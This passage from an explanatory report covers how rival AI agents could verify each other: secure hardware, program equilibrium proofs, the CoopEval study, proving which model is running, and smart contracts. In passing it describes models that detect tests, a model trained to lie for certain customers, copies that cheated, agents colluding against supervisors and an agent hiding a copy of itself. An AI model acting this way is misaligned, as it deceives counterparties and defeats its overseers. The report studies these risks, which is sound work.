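| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud providers registered with it | Only AMD chips |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner or another issuer | Only Intel chips |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that owns machines | A prototype so far |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Registration is expensive and may require physical inspection |

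*Mind the Gap*, a post on the forum of the research company Flashbots, describes such schemes as making the data centre's operator a second root of trust, alongside the chip's maker. This improves on relying on the buyer, but a dishonest technician at the data centre could still attach a device. The endorsements can also go out of date. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets a default lifetime of five years. If the provider sells a server after two years, the new owner may hold a valid endorsement for another three unless the verifier learns of the sale some other way.

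### Scaling Trust and working systems

The largest public effort in this area is *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate and check each other's claims securely. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, funds the programme and also paid for Bottazzi and Park's study.

One of the programme's three tracks funds open-source tools, such as software that turns a user's wishes into a security policy or negotiates a shared policy with another agent. Another funds fundamental research, including ways to verify sensor readings and manufacturing processes, which would help with batch 81 more directly than a TEE does. In the first round, which closed in March 2026, ARIA (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. It now accepts proposals for these two tracks at any time.

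The third track is the Arena, a public contest in which agents have to complete tasks without breaking their security policies while hostile teams try to make them fail. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), lists "verifiable forgetting" among the new kinds of contract agents could make. For example, a person could show a lender their financial history and be sure that it is deleted after the decision. ARIA recommends secure hardware for low-stakes dealings today, and slower cryptographic methods with stronger guarantees where more is at risk. By that standard, two companies could reasonably use a TEE to compare price limits for an ordinary shipment of cells, but should be more careful with a recipe that one of them depends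 on.

Most of the components are already in commercial use. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp relies on TEEs, though SC Media names it among the systems exposed to diverted connections. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which protection slowed Nvidia's processors by no more than 7%. But neither Stephenson and colleagues nor Bottazzi and Park describe an NDAI zone in which real companies have negotiated. Bottazzi and Park also tried a dating-style app that would reveal two users' profiles only if they matched, but they abandoned it as a test because the profiles varied too much to score consistently. A working zone would also be difficult to study because it releases no transcript when talks fail, so an outsider cannot see how much the agents told each other.

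## Agents that read each other's code, and proof of which model is running

Before two companies negotiate inside protected hardware, each can read the source code of the program that will hold both companies' secrets. Game theorists have studied what happens when the agents can also read each other's code. The buyer's agent could then work out what the seller's agent will do, rather than rely on a promise.

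### A test for identical code

Suppose the two companies trade once and act at the same time. The seller ships either sound cells or rejects, and the buyer sends either a good payment or one that will bounce. The payoffs below, with the seller's first, come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Here, each unit represents $10,000.

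| | Buyer pays | Buyer's payment bounces |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships sound cells | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Seller ships rejects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the buyer pays, the seller earns 3 by shipping rejects and 2 by shipping sound cells. If the payment bounces, the seller gets 0 with rejects and −1 with sound cells. The seller does better by cheating either way, and so does the buyer. Both therefore cheat and earn nothing, although an honest trade would have earned each of them 2.

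In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's text before it acts. Suppose both companies submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both cooperate and earn 2. If the seller switches to any other program, the texts differ, the buyer's program defects, and the seller earns at most 0. Neither company gains by changing its program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

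The test fails if two developers write the same program in different ways. Two programs that follow the same rule will both defect if one calls the other side "opponent" and the second calls it "counterpart", because their texts differ. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, cite earlier researchers who called the test too fragile for practical use. Two companies could agree on a text in advance, but any later correction by only one of them would break the match. A test for identical behaviour would be better, but no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

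### Cooperation based on proofs

Critch, Dennis and Russell study programs that try to prove what another program will do. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a formal proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Variable names no longer matter, because the proof concerns the other program's behaviour. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DUPOC either, since it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

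The outcome is much less obvious when DUPOC meets a copy of itself, but both copies cooperate if k is large enough. The first copy cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, and whether the second will depends on what it can prove about the first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and both copies would defect. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why they cooperate. Let p be the statement that both copies cooperate.

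1. If p has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so p is true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 by examining the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" can also prove p itself. Critch published a version for proofs of limited length in 2019.
4. So p has a proof, both copies find it, and they cooperate.

A prediction of defection can fulfil itself, just as a prediction of cooperation can. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will defect. If k is large enough, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC. By the same four steps, each finds a proof that the other will defect. With k set to 10, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of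 that fact fits into ten characters.

Experts misjudge these programs too. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". In an exercise marked easy, they ask what it does against a program that always cooperates, and answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every opponent. If the program defects, the statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true because its condition is false. The program therefore defects if it can prove that it will, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

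Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which the 2022 paper had left open. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions. If DUPOC cooperated, CUPOD would have to defect, but DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. So DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A company that submits the generous-looking CUPOD therefore loses 1 against DUPOC, and it earns nothing against another copy of CUPOD.

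Critch and colleagues suggest that two companies may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their internal rules to each other, they may start to defect. They would do better to adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know that they will" before becoming transparent.

Finding a proof by trying every possible string is infeasible, because 64 symbols can form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of fifty characters. But Critch and colleagues point out that a program can try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. The seller could send such a proof along with its code, and the buyer would only have to check it. This works for short programs written with proof in mind, but nobody yet knows how to write the proof for an agent whose decisions come from the billions of numbers in a language model.

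### Simulating the other program

A program can also run the other one to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program does when playing against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on this rule.

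If ε is 5% and two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one happens to cooperate unconditionally, which takes about 20 levels on average. The level above copies it, and so does every level up to the top, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, so it earns 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average, compared with 2 when both programs cooperate.

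A program could cheat by cooperating when it is being simulated and defecting when the trade is real. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore prevent the programs from detecting how deep in the chain of simulations they are running.

Reading code has worked poorly in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the programs in a 2013 tournament could read each other's code, but analysing it proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament supplied a simulator instead. Language models are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces code with strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. The model can then recognise two strategies as conditionally cooperative even when their wording differs.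 But a model that disregards differences in wording might also miss an exception in a strategy's details.

### Revealing a secret only if the other side does

All these programs decide how to act, but agents often also need to decide what to reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. If the second country's army is strong and the first country knew that, it would offer a better split and they would avoid war. But the inspectors who confirmed the army's strength would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. The second country therefore refuses inspection, and the two may go to war although both would prefer a settlement.

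Disclosure would be safe if the second country could first make sure that the first will not misuse what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a device, such as a program, that makes both decisions after examining the other devices:

- it reveals its owner's secret to another player only if that player's device is of the agreed kind;
- it carries out the agreed plan only if all the devices are of that kind, and otherwise punishes whoever deviated, without revealing anything to them.

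They prove that these devices can support, in equilibrium, any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

The devices could have let the failed sale between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 go through. In that sale, the goods cost the seller 22.4 and were worth 26.6 to the buyer. If each agent had run a program that revealed the agent's limit only to a program with the same rule, and then traded at the midpoint, the price would have been 24.5 and each side would have gained 2.1.

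But if the seller's program could falsely report a cost of 26, the price would be 26.3 and the seller would gain 3.9. DiGiovanni and Clifton rule this out by assuming that others can verify every disclosure, so a player may stay silent but cannot disclose anything false. That assumption is reasonable for a test record signed by an independent laboratory, but much less so for a company's lowest acceptable price, which may exist only in the company's instructions to its agent.

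Their devices also have to recognise each other, which brings back the problem of matching texts. DiGiovanni and Clifton offer a version based on simulation that accepts any program with the right behaviour, but it lets a player gain slightly by deviating. With ε at 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff. Sharing the code may also reveal the secret in it to the other side. They suggest keeping the secret in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something it should not.

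### Whether language models find the cooperative equilibrium

A theorem can show that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the agents still have to find it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do, with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It compared six players in more than 50,000 decisions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each player to maximise its own points.

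Four of the five games were dilemmas in which selfish play leads to a bad result. The fifth, the stag hunt, was a baseline because cooperation is already an equilibrium in that game. The table shows average scores across the four dilemmas, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means universal cooperation. The last column comes from a simulated population in which the more successful models became more common.

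| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | New partners see what a player did recently | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, long record | They also see what that player's past partners did, and so on | 0.23 | Not measured |
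| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with published rules choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. With an 80% chance of another round, players who always cooperate can expect 2/0.2 = 10 points each. A player that defects can expect only 3 + 0.8 × 1/0.2 = 7 if both players defect in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but only if each player expects the other to retaliate.

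A contract can remove the need for such expectations. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector pays its victim 2. Then, whatever the other player does, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the foundation's own account (Tewolde), suggests that models did well with contracts and mediation because these made the consequences explicit. With reputation, a model had to interpret a history, and the longer record made matters worse. In 58% of decisions under reputation, the models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions.

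The models also had to design the contracts and mediators and vote on them, and some of their proposals were poor. In the trust game, Claude's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other players' contracts. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so even a sound contract does not guarantee cooperation.

Tewolde stresses that the ranking may not hold for other versions of the same mechanisms, and it may not hold for newer models either. More importantly for agents that distrust each other, the researchers' software enforced every contract and made every mediator follow its published rules. Agents from rival companies would first have to find a mediator or enforcer that both trust. The study also did not test agents that read each other's code.

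A follow-up by Tewolde's group comes closer to that. When models were given a score for how similar they were to the other player, they generally cooperated more if the score was higher. But it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or was arbitrary. So an agent may be able to exploit such models just by claiming to be very similar to them.

### Is this the program that is running?

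A seller could show the buyer DUPOC and run something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent must demonstrate that the code it shared governs its behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes, leaving aside random choices, are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would then defect, however much code they had shown each other.

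Partial information about an opponent's identity can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight simple programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent's identity. In one series, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information to cooperate. The researchers also study cooperation as a danger, because agents that can cooperate can collude against the people supervising them.

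When an agent runs on a language model, the buyer needs to know which weights (the numbers that define the model) produced an answer. In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss such problems. Their summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proving which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, and notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype.

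| Method | Cost | Accuracy | What the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Little for the seller, but the checker reruns the model | More than 98% of tokens match, and larger changes show up statistically | The reference copy of the model and whoever runs it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 14 hours for one answer in a 2026 test with a large model | Exact for the parts proved | The mathematics and the choice of which parts to prove |
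| Hardware attestation | A slowdown of 7% or less in tests on Nvidia processors | Exact for the software it measures | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access |

In recomputation, a checker gives the same input to its own copy of the model and compares the outputs. But honest runs can differ, because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 after each addition. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, set to choose the most likely word every time, gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input.

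The method has the seller and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens (words or parts of words) then match, and most mismatches occur where the model's top choices were nearly tied. With 300 tokens, the checker could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a copy with its weights compressed to four bits each. Small changes are harder to detect when the seller and the checker use different processors. The seller should not choose the seed, since it could try many and keep the answer it liked best.

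Another check, which appears to take less compute, compares fingerprints of the model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues got this to work with only two tokens, but it cannot show that the model wrote the text, because the manufacturer could type "batch 81 passed", feed the sentence through the genuine model and record the correct fingerprints.

Disputes would be simpler if a model's runs could be repeated exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which two honest runs match bit for bit, so any difference is evidence of a fault. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that fixing the order of every calculation slows the model, because graphics processors can then do less work in parallel. Its method instead runs the model normally, checks the result afterwards and redoes the parts that differ.

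A more basic drawback of recomputation for rivals is that the checker needs the model's weights. That isn't a problem when a seller uses a model that anyone can download, but the developer of a secret model would have to give a copy to an auditor that both sides trust.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because the buyer can check it without seeing the weights, but producing one is still far too slow for a conversation. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a mid-sized model would take about 18 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run with Llama-2-70B, a larger model, that took 13.9 hours. Recording the calculation in whole numbers took almost all of that time. Sealing the record in 163 pieces and proving five of them took 21 minutes, and an ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds.

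Proving only five pieces saves time but can miss a change. If the checker picks the five at random after the seller has sealed every piece, it catches a change to a single piece only about 3% of the time. Substituting a different model would alter nearly every piece, so the checker would almost certainly notice. At the workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how quickly proof times have been falling, and the organisers think real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible in the coming years.

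Attestation is the only one of the three that is fast enough for everyday use without a second copy of the model. It is open to the same physical attacks on protected hardware, and *AViD Workshop 2026* says that present systems are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The workshop's summary recommends supplementing the chips' reports with outside measurements, such as power consumption, when a hostile government runs the data centre. These measurements show roughly what kind of work the machines are doing, but would not identify a particular answer about batch 81.

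### A known model with unknown intentions

Even if the buyer has perfect proof that the selling agent runs a particular set of weights, it cannot tell from those weights whether the model will lie about a battery test. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network's commitments may be hidden in its parameters, and that independently trained agents may be unable to understand each other's. A developer could also have trained the model to be honest except when a certain customer or product appears.

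The buyer could test the verified model by questioning it thousands of times. Duclaux and colleagues note that such tests deter cheating only if the model cannot distinguish them from real use, and current models often can. Copies of a model with the same weights can also behave differently. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, some copies cheated while others reported the cheating. Two agents that verify they run the same model therefore have much weaker grounds for cooperation than two copies of Tennenholtz's one-line program.

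The weights also don't show what the manufacturer has told the model about the batch. Proof of which model is running is still useful, because it lets the buyer use what others have learned about that model. If an auditor has tested one version, the seller cannot substitute another without the buyer noticing, but the buyer then relies on the auditor's tests.

### Building a successor together

In a proposal called secure joint construction, two agents could build a third agent to replace them both. They bargain over a program that will act for both, then build the new agent together, each watching to make sure that it runs the agreed program. Then they transfer all their resources to it and shut down. Neither has to prove anything about its own code, because the old agents no longer control anything.

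A simple model shows why this could be stable. Each player sends a program to a trusted construction service, which builds one machine for each different program it receives. Players can then hand their resources to a machine, which makes their moves in the game for them. Both companies send the same program, which cooperates if both have handed over their resources and defects otherwise. If both do so, each earns 2 in the battery trade. If the buyer keeps its resources and makes its own move, the machine defects on the seller's behalf and the buyer earns at most 0.

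The model still needs the test for identical text, because the service has to recognise that the two programs are the same. Bargaining makes this less of a problem, since the agents can agree on one text before they submit it. But both agents now have to trust the construction service. Without it, they have to trust the chips, software tools and machines they use to build the successor, which one agent may have tampered with beforehand.

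Inspection is also limited by how well the inspectors understand what they see. Two agents can check a hundred lines of code, but if the successor is a large neural network, they may watch every step of its training and still not know what it will do. One agent could supply training data that gives the successor a hidden preference for that agent's side.

During the handover, the first agent to transfer its resources must trust the other to follow, unless an escrow transfers both sets at once. An agent might also keep back a bank account, a customer list or a copy of itself. Commercial agents also rarely own what they control. The battery manufacturer is unlikely to let its selling agent give the factory to a new entity or shut itself down permanently. A joint program that controls only one payment and the title to one batch is far more realistic, and it would need little intelligence.

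### Smart contracts as commitment devices

Smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold the bets on Polymarket, are existing programs of this kind. Both agents can read the code before they deposit anything, and they know this code is what will run because the many computers that maintain the blockchain execute it and compare the results. The trust anchor is the majority of those computers. This is recomputation again, on programs small enough to repeat exactly.

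In the battery trade, either side earns $10,000 more by cheating than by trading honestly, whatever the other does. Suppose each company deposits $15,000 in a contract that confiscates the deposit of anyone who cheats. A seller that ships rejects to a paying buyer now earns $15,000 instead of $30,000, while an honest seller still earns $20,000. Because the deposit is larger than the gain from cheating, honest trade becomes the better choice for both companies.

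However, the contract has to determine who cheated. It can check whether the buyer has paid if the payment is on the same blockchain, but it cannot check whether the cells are sound. It therefore binds the buyer much more firmly than the seller, unless an oracle or a laboratory reports on the cells, in which case the seller's penalty depends on that report. A successor agent that controlled a warehouse could inspect the cells itself, but the buyer would need much more evidence about how that agent worked.

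*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Crapis and colleagues, points out that such devices already coordinate trading programs with millions to billions of dollars at stake, against opponents who try to exploit them. That is a harder test than any of the laboratory games. But the paper also uses blockchains to illustrate security problems that cooperating AI agents could face, in particular the profit that people can make by deciding the order of transactions. Someone with that power could, for example, delay a deposit until its deadline has passed. On most blockchains anyone can also read a contract's data, so a contract is a poor place to store a secret price limit.

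A contract enforces its terms even when they contain a mistake. If the companies write "any test" when they mean "the latest test", the contract will pay out on Monday's pass even after Wednesday's failure. It will also enforce a harmful promise, such as a bribe to the token holders who vote on a refund, as reliably as a useful one.
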